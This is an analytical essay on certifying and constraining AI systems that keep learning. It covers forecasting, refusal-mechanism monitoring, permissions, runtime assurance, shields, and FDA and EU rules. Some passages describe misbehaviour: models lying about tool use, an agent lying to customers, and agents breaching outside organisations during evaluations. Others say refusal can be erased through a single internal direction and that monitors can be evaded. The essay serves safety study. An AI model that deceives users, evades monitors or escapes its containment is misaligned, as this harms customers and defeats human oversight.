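In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubled every day, a difference of one part in a million would reach full size in about 20 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Weather forecasters have this problem even though they understand the equations of the atmosphere well. Learning systems may have it too, because the operations that mix information in a model's context or manage its memory are highly non-linear. Adding randomness doesn't remove the problem. Users' reactions might dampen or amplify the differences, and earlier researchers found chaos even in a game between two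 simple learners.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors. An attractor is a set of states that the system moves towards from any starting point within a surrounding region, called its basin. For example, a CodeBot with mostly cautious notes might retrieve those notes, act cautiously and then write another cautious note, while a CodeBot with mostly permissive notes might become steadily more permissive. If every copy in the sandbox starts without notes and ends up cautious, the evaluators will never see the permissive attractor. But if a customer imports a folder of permissive notes, their CodeBot could reach it within a day. An attacker might also steer CodeBot there deliberately, and it could stay there long after the attack had ended.

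A system can be chaotic or have multiple attractors without having both problems. Each is much easier to find than to rule out. Two nearly identical copies that rapidly diverge are enough to demonstrate chaos, and a single run that settles somewhere new demonstrates another attractor. Ruling out either problem requires showing that it is absent across every state the system could ever be in. A thousand well-behaved runs in a sandbox don't show this, because customers may take the system into states that never arose in those runs.

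This asymmetry is a serious problem for a mathematical guarantee but matters less for a statistical claim, because the calculation with 300 histories holds whether or not the system is chaotic, as long as the histories resemble real ones. Chaos also isn't necessarily dangerous, because a system can move unpredictably within an invariant set of safe states.

A proof can sometimes establish the claim about every state. If CodeBot's update rule is a contraction, small differences can't grow, and copies that receive the same experiences can't settle permanently into different habits. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use contractive rules. They also suggest stopping a system from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably handle, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts fail. The goals that developers build in also matter, because a system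 that seeks out novelty will probably be harder to predict, while one that avoids surprise may get stuck in a bad attractor.

Some people might object that no general-purpose learning system could avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that this may be true, but that nobody can tell without evidence. They want evaluators to start collecting it from systems that already learn through their context and memory. That seems right to me, because the weather analogy shows what could go wrong but not whether CodeBot becomes unpredictable after a day or after ten years.

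### Simulating a release

OpenAI has tested a simpler kind of forecast on a large scale. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed personal details, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to the new model's real traffic and compared the results.

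The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For disallowed content, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 rate changes that were by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 of the 13.

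The correlation sounds more impressive than it is. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast can correlate well just by knowing which are common. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when something changed: it beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

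| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and calculate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. They froze these forecasts before looking at the results, but they had changed the method after GPT-5.4 was already public.

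The simulation has the clear advantage of not looking like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick out evaluations, it flagged about 5% of both real and simulated conversations, but at least 98.9% of the tasks in each traditional evaluation. But the simulation misses rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The study also excluded business customers and conversations with attachments, and the main forecasts covered only the next reply. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that keep changing. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a second model imitated the tools' responses. With access to the original code and past tool results, it produced runs that another model could barely distinguish from real ones.

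The method would be fairly easy to apply to a system like Composer. Cursor could replay a sample of recent requests through each new set of weights before releasing it, and find out within hours how accurate the forecast was. Such frequent feedback might improve the forecasts faster than OpenAI's occasional releases can.

It is much harder to forecast what a system will be like after months of learning. Replaying a conversation leaves out CodeBot's notes unless the developer restores them too, and even then it shows only how today's CodeBot would reply. A simulation run in January to predict July's CodeBot would have to include the notes CodeBot writes, users' reactions to its replies, and everything it learns from those reactions. Small errors could build up. If the simulation made a failure rate 10% too high each week, on top of earlier errors, its forecast would be about 12 times too high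 after 26 weeks.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one release than between that release and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of the variation within a release. If forecasts are uncertain for models whose weights don't change in use, they will probably be worse for models whose weights do. Forecasting may be most promising when developers start from the actual state of each system, or of a sample of systems, forecast a short period ahead, and repeat and check the forecast every week.

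### Looking for the refusal mechanism

A developer with access to the weights can also monitor the system's internal activity. If evaluators knew which mechanism made CodeBot refuse, they could check whether that mechanism still worked after each update instead of waiting for failures.

Some evidence supports this. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern, called a direction, in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Erasing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

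To use this as a check on updates, evaluators would need to do several things:

- find the mechanism in the tested version and show, by erasing and adding it, that it causes refusals;
- find it again after the update, because training may have moved it;
- repeat the erasing and adding in the new version, because a pattern can still be present but no longer affect the output;
- show that the model has no other way of producing the harmful answer that bypasses the mechanism.

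Work from 2025 suggests that the last two steps are hard. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal can depend on several independent directions, so a developer who monitors only one may miss a change in another. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. A monitor that tracked only this representation would therefore have missed that the models had started to comply.

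The same finding suggests that a different kind of monitor could work. If a model still recognises harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them, a separate program can detect that recognition and block the answer. This is less ambitious than certifying that the model still refuses them, but more practical. It also depends on the recognition surviving later updates.

The check is much simpler for a CodeBot that learns only by writing notes. Its weights stay the same, so evaluators need to locate the mechanism only once. They can then test whether a set of notes weakens it by giving CodeBot the same harmful requests with and without the notes. For a system like Composer, they would have to repeat the search every five hours. Software could do much of that work, but I don't know of any demonstration that such a check remains reliable over hundreds of real updates.

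### Monitors that become outdated

Developers usually tune a monitor on the version they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that such a monitor, like the original test, treats the system as fixed. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might keep raising alarms about things the system has since learned to handle, or miss a new kind of failure because the reasoning behind it looks unfamiliar. Xie similarly cites work on groups of agents which found that a fixed baseline may be inadequate once the agents learn. Recent models can also sometimes evade their monitors.

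The objection applies to some monitors more than others. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores an answer after each step and raises an alarm when the scores are, say, 20 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. It estimates these probabilities from a sample of earlier answers, so it can become unreliable if CodeBot starts to make different kinds of mistakes. A monitor that counts confirmed failures, such as crashes or stolen passwords, doesn't depend on how CodeBot works, so it remains valid however CodeBot changes, as long as people keep finding and reporting the failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues also expect filters for things like toxic language to keep working, because learning doesn't change what counts as toxic.

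Retraining the monitor on recent data would help, but then someone has to check the changes in the monitor too. If it learns from its own past outputs, it may gradually come to accept whatever CodeBot does. Comparing CodeBot only with last month's version has a similar effect, and is as vulnerable to slow decline as Feng's Reset policy.

Checking a random sample by hand is more reliable but takes a lot of work. If CodeBot fails on 0.1% of requests and the monitor no longer catches any of the failures, people who check 3,000 random answers that the monitor passed have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure (by the rule of three). If the monitor still catches half of the failures, the answers it passes contain only half as many, so the same chance takes about 6,000 checks. Planting known failures to see whether the monitor flags them takes much less work, but it tests only the kinds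 of failure that somebody has already thought of.

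## Limits on what a system may do and how far it may change

A company whose monitor may miss some failures can still limit the damage they do. According to premise 5, a limit enforced from outside holds however the system changes. If that is true, limits are especially valuable for a system that keeps changing, because nobody has to know what it has learned. The company can limit what the system does, for example by capping its daily spending, and how far it changes, for example by deleting its notes after a month.

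### Permissions, budgets and isolation

The simplest limit on action is a permission. Suppose CodeBot's login lets it read the company's code but not change anything on the production servers. If CodeBot sends those servers a command to change something, they check its login and reject the command. The check doesn't use CodeBot's notes or weights, so the result is the same in July as in January.

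*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual limits on agents. Under least privilege, each tool gets only the access its task requires, and each password opens only what the agent needs. Programs the agent writes run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to anything important. Budgets limit resources such as money, running time or tokens.

A permission determines which actions an agent can take, but not what it uses them for. Qi and colleagues mention a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could expose confidential data without the user doing anything. An assistant may have good reasons both to read private files and to contact people outside the company, but having both permissions makes a leak possible.

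Permissions are usually stored in the harness, which a self-evolving agent can rewrite. If CodeBot can edit the file that lists its permissions, it can grant itself new ones. Wei and colleagues therefore call for independent safeguards on an agent's learning, its privileges and its most consequential actions.

### A refund agent with a daily limit

Suppose an online shop uses an agent like the one that Shao and colleagues simulated, which learned to grant refunds for good ratings. The shop's payment service limits the agent's refunds to $2,000 a day:

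1. The agent requests a refund.
2. The payment service adds the amount to the total for the day.
3. If the result is at most $2,000, the service pays the refund and saves the new total. Otherwise it refuses and passes the request to an employee.

The total starts at zero and increases only in the third step, so it can never exceed $2,000. This proof doesn't mention the agent's weights, notes or intentions. The limit holds if the agent becomes far too generous, if a fraudster takes control of it, or if the shop replaces it with a different model. The most that the shop can lose in refunds is

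maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone stops the agent

The maximum is $14,000 if an employee reviews the refunds once a week, and $730,000 a year if nobody reviews them. The limit makes a slow monitor less dangerous because the shop can calculate in advance how much a late alarm could cost.

The proof depends on details of the payment service. If the service handles two requests for $1,500 at the same moment, and checks both before it saves either total, it will pay $3,000. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after. Ten copies of the agent with separate limits can pay $20,000 a day. If the agent can issue vouchers, which the payment service doesn't count, the refund limit doesn't cap their cost.

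The limit also doesn't restrict what the agent tells customers. The agent might learn that conversations end sooner if it falsely says that a refund is on its way or that the customer has no legal right to one. It could tell these lies to every customer without paying out a cent. The limit can even make matters worse, because once the agent has paid out $2,000, it can't pay the next customer who deserves a refund. Restricting the agent to 500 conversations a day would limit how many customers it deceives, but not the harm to each of them. If the agent makes promises that a court would enforce, the shop's own losses could also exceed the limit.

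### Runtime assurance

When the payment service refuses a refund, an employee can still pay it tomorrow, but in other settings doing nothing isn't safe. An aircraft in a dive, for example, has to pull up. Runtime assurance handles such cases by having a simple, verified component take over when a complex, unverified one leaves a safe range.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified component was a student pilot. He passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then saved him by levelling the wings and pulling the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

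The Simplex architecture, a common design for runtime assurance, works like this:

1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that keeps learning, proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates what state the action would lead to and checks whether that state is in the safe range.
3. If it is, the action goes ahead.
4. If it isn't, a switch gives control to a simple controller that engineers have already verified.

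A state is in the safe range only if the simple controller can still prevent an accident from there. The range therefore has to exclude some states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed but is going to.

Suppose the simple controller can only brake, and slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. A car moving at speed *v* then needs

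*v*² ÷ (2 × 5)

metres to stop, which is 40 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second. If the car is 45 metres from the wall and the complex controller wants to hold its speed for another tenth of a second, the car will be 43 metres away, so the monitor allows it. At 41 metres, the same action would leave only 39, so the monitor switches to the brake and the car stops one metre from the wall.

Braking from any state in the safe range keeps the car in that range, and the monitor permits any other action only if it also keeps the car there. The safe range is therefore an invariant set, whatever the complex controller proposes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the capability but has authority over the machine only while the monitor's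 conditions hold.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the complex controller without repeating the safety verification. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while it was running.

In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that allows the complex controller to take over again and retrains it during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. Safety doesn't depend on whether this retraining works, because the monitor still checks every action.

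The proof applies to the car in the calculation, and the real car may differ. If a wet road halves the braking, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs 80 metres to stop. If it starts braking 41 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. The designer can assume the worst road, but then the car must start braking 80 metres from the wall even when the road is dry.

CodeBot can get into similar positions. If it is halfway through moving a customer database to a new server, cutting off its access may leave half the records on each server. A monitor that checks only whether each command is permitted won't prevent this. Before the move starts, something has to check that a simple program could restore the old database from any point in the move.

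### Shields

Shielding applies the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a precise statement of what must never happen and a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice.

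In one example, a learner controls the valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve must stay in its new position for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the learner can close it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. For a similar reason, the shield opens the valve while the tank still holds a few litres.

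To find such rules, the method treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move the model allows. The tank's game has 602 positions. A computer finds those from which the learner can avoid failure forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to any of the others. Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model of the environment.

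The learner may never become safe. If the shield replaces an unsafe choice and the learner receives the reward for the safe one, nothing trains the learner to stop making unsafe choices. Penalizing them may help, but doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that the shield has to stay on after training. An operator who removed it after a year without accidents might find that the shield had been preventing them.

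A shield also protects only against what its model includes. If a burst pipe let in 4 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 12 litres and make the tank overflow. In the game, any position where the environment has departed from the model counts as a win for the learner, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

### Limiting how far a system can change

A developer can cap the distance between the version in use and the tested version, and reject or scale back any update that would exceed the cap. Measuring from the tested version matters because a cap on each update would let small changes add up. With a cap of 1% from the tested version, the total variation bound limits the rise in the failure rate to 1 percentage point, however many updates there are. A rise of that size is still too much for rare harms, and the distance is hard to measure. Once the system reaches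 the cap, it may also have to give up something it has learned before it can learn anything else.

Another option is a frozen core. The developer keeps most of the system exactly as evaluators tested it and puts everything the system learns in a separate part, such as a file of notes or a small add-on to the weights. Removing that part restores the tested version. But while the learned part is attached, the frozen core guarantees little about behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues found with agents whose weights never changed. The core is more useful if it contains the components that enforce other limits, so that learning can't alter them.

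Readable memory makes changes easier to trace. Wei and colleagues note that people can inspect instructions, notes and code directly and compare versions, whereas explaining how two sets of weights differ may take further experiments. If CodeBot starts writing exploits, an employee can search for every note that mentions them. Searching works better for finding a single bad note than for detecting the combined effect of many harmless ones. There may also be too much to read. If 10,000 customers each have a CodeBot that writes one note a night, they will accumulate 3.65 million notes in a year. Because text is easy to copy, a bad habit stored in a file may also spread to other agents more easily than one stored in weights.

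Expiry deletes anything the system learned more than a fixed time ago. This pulls the system back towards its tested state, much as the deletions did in the contraction example. If CodeBot's notes last 30 days, evaluators can concentrate on simulating 30 days of use instead of ten years. But CodeBot might read an old note and write a new one that repeats it, so an idea could last for years even though each note is deleted after 30 days. A full reset to the tested version would prevent this. Both expiry and resets also delete the corrections CodeBot has learned, so the security team may have to make the same complaint every month.

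Finally, a developer can roll the system back to a saved earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This is harder when the damage is gradual. If CodeBot's refusals began to weaken in March and nobody noticed until June, last week's copy has the same fault, and February's copy lacks everything useful that CodeBot has learned since. Rollback also can't retrieve a password that CodeBot has emailed to a stranger, or money that a refund agent has paid out. The shop would also need a daily limit on refunds to cap the loss before anyone rolls the agent back.

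### Certifying the limit

A sceptic could object that constraints still require certification. The shop relies on its payment service, and the driver relies on the monitor and the brakes, so somebody has to certify those. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a version of Simplex in which engineers certify beforehand that the simple controller keeps the machine within a prescribed safe region.

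This is true, but the payment service, like the network around CodeBot, is much easier to certify than the agent because it is simpler and doesn't learn. Its three-step rule works the same way however the agent behaves, so an update to the agent can't invalidate the certificate. A constraint without these features is much less useful. If the shop used a second AI model to judge whether each refund was reasonable, somebody would have to certify that model, and perhaps recertify it whenever the agent learned to phrase its requests differently.

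Engineers can further shrink the part that must be proven in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the simple backup controller with checks during operation. In a design of this kind described by Hobbs and colleagues, the backup controller proposes a complete escape route, and a checker confirms that the route ends in a known safe state. If the backup later fails to find a new safe route, the system follows the last one that passed. The backup can be a neural network because the guarantee depends on the checker. In a case study by Mehmood and colleagues, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with one another, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

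The objection therefore improves the argument more than it refutes it. A proof that a continually changing system never refunds more than $2,000 a day is a certificate, because it shows that the system has a stated property over a stated period. So people can certify limits on the whole system without certifying the behaviour of the part that learns, and it is wrong to say that nobody can certify such a system.

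The component that enforces a limit can itself cause harm. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost, complexity, parts that can break and openings for attackers. The F-16's system might respond to a faulty navigation signal by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground, so the designers included checks for such faults. They also had to prevent the system from activating during landing or refuelling. Separate limits can also conflict. An aircraft that turns to avoid the ground may enter a no-fly zone, and a shop whose agent has reached its refund limit may miss a legal deadline for paying a customer.

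### Harms that are hard to write as rules

The specification for the water tank was four short lines. Nobody can write a comparable one for good medical advice, because whether advice is bad depends on the patient, what they do with it, and facts that may not be known for years. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems. Even a precisely specified property may be impossible to check while the system is in use. Zheng and colleagues give several reasons, including that the property may depend on hidden physical conditions, future behaviour, or calculations that take too long.

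One way to constrain a changing system is to limit something measurable that the harm depends on. A hospital could require a doctor's signature on every prescription that an assistant suggests, and a bank could let its assistant advise only on investments below $1,000. Limits like these reduce the harm from bad advice without improving the advice. They may also become less effective over time, since a doctor who signs 200 prescriptions a day may stop reading them.

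Zheng and colleagues propose converting what a neural network perceives into an explicit description, such as a list of objects with their positions and the uncertainty about each, so that a monitor can check more rules. But a rule about pedestrians won't help if the network describes a pedestrian as a shadow. If the network keeps learning, an update can also change what the rule covers without anyone editing the rule. For example, if the shop's limit applied only to payments that the agent labelled as refunds, it would fail as soon as the agent learned to label them as replacements. The payment service avoids this problem by counting the money rather than relying on the agent's labels.

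A company can also have another model judge each answer and block the bad ones. That may prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't give the same kind of assurance as the refund limit. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold chosen through testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. The judge can become outdated, like any monitor tuned on earlier answers. Premise 5 therefore offers little help with bad advice and deception, because nobody can state the limit that is supposed to hold.

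### Gaps that a more capable system can find

The Simplex proof covers every sequence of actions that the complex controller could propose, so even a cleverer controller can defeat it only where the model is wrong, for example by using a route that the designers left out, like the vouchers. But a more capable system may try more actions, which would make it more likely to find such a gap. If one unusual action in 10,000 gets past a limit, a system that tries 100 such actions has about a 1% chance of finding a gap, while one that tries 50,000 has about a 99% chance. A system that learns from its successes has to find the gap only once, and a shared memory could pass the discovery to every copy. Composer's broken tool calls show that a system can find a gap without trying to escape.

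Agents have already acted outside the environments that were supposed to contain them. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had found that a large group of its own agents probably carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers a similar disclosure from Anthropic about evaluations going back to April.

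Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, so the limit in that case seems to have failed more because nobody had set it up properly than because a stronger model arrived. Both cases still count against premise 5, because they show that a limit can fail in practice even when the company relying on it is an AI developer.

Developers can choose limits that remove an ability over limits that try to recognise its misuse, since a computer with no network connection gives an agent less to exploit than a filter that reads its messages. They can also combine limits that work in different ways. If two limits each fail once in 100 attempts, independently of each other, both fail together only once in 10,000, although a capable agent might find a weakness that they share. Whenever a new version is much more capable than the last, developers can have people and strong models try to break the limits.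 This requires some testing, but the limits being tested stay the same, and the tests are not repeated after every update.

Premise 5 therefore needs the condition that a limit holds whatever the system becomes, provided that the designers have covered every route to the harm. For the refund limit, the routes might be a short list of ways to move money, which an accountant could check. Nobody can list all the routes open to a capable agent with a general-purpose computer and an internet connection. How far the designers can trust their list then depends partly on how capable the system has become, which the premise was supposed to make irrelevant.

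### What limits cost

Limits can also be so tight that the system is no longer worth using. An agent that may not issue refunds will never lose the shop money that way, but it won't be much use to customers.

In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every setting, and usually better. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to performance. But these were simulations with clear rules, where the researchers could build suitable models of the environment. Safeguards can hurt performance much more in agents built on language models. Both the skill filter that Mao and colleagues tested and Singh's monitor reduced the number of tasks that agents completed.

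How much Simplex restricts a system depends on how accurately engineers can work out the safe range. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that the complex controller can operate only within the simple controller's certified region. If that region is much smaller than it could be, the system will often switch to the simple controller when there is no danger. For mobile robots, they reduce this problem by using several simple controllers and having the system work out a safe region for its current situation. In their tests, the robots stayed safe even when the researchers introduced faults.

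The shop can estimate from its own records how often its limit would interfere with honest refunds. If these average $1,200 a day, with a standard deviation of $300 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a limit of $2,000 would interfere on one or two days a year. Lowering the limit to $1,500 would reduce the maximum loss by a quarter but interfere on about 58 days a year.

People tend to remove limits that get in their way. The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third among its goals, after doing no harm and not interfering. They measured when pilots flying towards the ground felt they had to pull up, and used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. Pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead them to do so. The essay *Non-termination* predicts that people will relax limits on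 AI systems too, but the F-16 example suggests that they are less likely to do so if a limit rarely interferes with legitimate work.

Limiting what a system may do can also make it reasonable to let the system learn more. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers adopt runtime assurance partly because they want to update complex software quickly without repeating an expensive verification. If the shop caps its losses, it can let the agent experiment with refund decisions. The cap doesn't justify experiments with what the agent tells customers, so the shop might restrict the agent to approved statements about refunds and the law. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job. If a fixed rule can decide most refunds, the shop may not need a learning agent for them.

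## What regulators and safety engineers accept as assurance

Some AI systems, such as software for reading X-rays, need a regulator's permission before a company can sell them. Regulators have to decide now what to approve, even though researchers don't agree on whether anyone can certify a learning system. They could approve one version, the procedure that produces new versions, or a set of limits that every version must stay within.

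### Medical devices that change under a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on learning software in April 2019. Until then it had typically authorised only "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use, and manufacturers had to apply again to make a significant change. The paper suggested that manufacturers describe future changes in their first application, so that the FDA could review the device and the changes together. In February 2020 the agency authorised heart ultrasound software with a plan for future changes, and in December 2022 Congress wrote the idea into law.

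The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it. The agency reissued it under the same title in August 2025, and the 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
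- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. If the plan lists a change and the manufacturer follows the plan's protocol, it can release the new version after documenting the change in its own records. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the 2025 text, stress that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. But the manufacturer does not have to make the changes it planned.

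The guidance explicitly covers what the FDA calls continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. The pass marks still apply, so a device that learns this way needs an automatic check that blocks any update that fails them. The plan should also state whether every device will get the same update or whether updates will differ between hospitals or patients.

This approach suits narrow devices because the FDA expects specific, planned changes. CodeBot's developer couldn't list in January everything CodeBot might learn from one company by July.

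### Three updates to a chest X-ray program

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows one kind of change, which is retraining on images from additional brands of X-ray machine. Under the protocol, the company must test each new version on 400 new X-rays of collapsed lungs. These have to come from hospitals that supplied no training images, because the FDA wants test data to be independent and generally from different sites. A version passes if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs it finds is above 90%. (A real protocol would also limit false alarms and check the results for different groups of patients.)

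The company retrains the program for a new brand. The new version finds 364 of the 400, or 91%, but the lower end of the interval is about 88%, so the version fails and hospitals keep the old one. The company gathers more training images and tries again with 400 new test X-rays. The program now finds 376, or 94%, and the lower end of the interval is about 91%. The company can release this version without asking the FDA. It should also tell users what changed and how well the program now performs.

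The protocol needs a limit on such retries. A version that really finds only 90% of collapsed lungs has up to a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but if the company submitted ten equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passed would be up to 22%.

For its third update, the company retrains the program to read children's X-rays. The plan doesn't mention children, so a good test result isn't enough, and the company will probably have to apply again.

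Like the Baseline policy that Feng and colleagues tested, the fixed pass mark limits bio-creep but doesn't protect later gains. If the program improved to 97%, the company could still replace it with a version that found 94%.

The law also stops unreviewed changes from lowering the standard for competitors. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. Unlike Baseline's reference, the version used for comparison can change, but only after the FDA has cleared the new one in a later application.

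### Planned learning under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main testing duties on high-risk uses. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but a coding assistant like CodeBot normally would not. Before releasing screening software, the provider must itself carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the software against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

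Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

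Hiring software could therefore learn from recruiters' decisions all year without a new assessment, if the provider had described how it would learn and how its performance might change. The article doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. An assessor could check a statement that the software will retrain every month and stay between 85% and 92% accuracy, but a statement that it will improve with use would give the assessor almost nothing to check.

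Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later. Suppose two colleges each send 50 equally good applicants. Because of a small bias, the software recommends 12 from the first and 8 from the second. Recruiters interview only these applicants and hire a quarter of them, three from the first college and two from the second. If the software learns only from who was hired, it will rate the first college's applicants higher and recommend even more of them next time. Nobody interviews the applicants it rejects, so it gets no data that could correct the bias. A provider could reduce this risk by having recruiters also interview a few applicants chosen at random.

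Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems, including frozen ones, must also collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and use the data to check that the system still complies.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment took effect in July. The amendment postponed the rules for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It will therefore be some time before anyone knows how much learning a provider can successfully describe in advance.

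### How long should a certificate last?

Certificates for ordinary products often remain valid for a fixed period unless the product changes substantially. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes little sense for AI. The paper draws on interviews conducted between August and November 2022 with 26 experts (14 technical specialists in industry, eight researchers and four assessors). Co-author Bena summarises the findings in *New Paper Accepted*, writing that AI systems change by accident, through occasional updates, or by design because they learn.

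The interviewees said it is hard to predict whether new training data will change a system a little or a lot. Assessors often have to re-examine the whole system after each round of learning, and the cost is a major reason companies avoid systems that learn continually. Many companies rarely retrain their systems because they worry that retraining will make them worse.

A system can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. The paper gives the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company whose software suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. The software's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. A three-year certificate issued that January would have been misleading within weeks. The initial assessment can also miss rare cases. One interviewee described health software that analysed how people walked. It performed well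 in testing but later failed on a patient whose rare illness affected their movement, and the developers at first blamed the hardware.

Brecker and colleagues therefore propose setting each certificate's validity period according to how quickly the system and its surroundings change and how much harm an error could do. They want assessors to repeat their checks continuously or after specified events, using sampling and automated tools, and to tell customers plainly what the assessment couldn't cover. They say the effort should depend on the stakes, so software that sorts tomatoes by colour needs much less checking than software that decides on loans. They also object to keeping learning systems off the market while admitting static ones that gradually become outdated.

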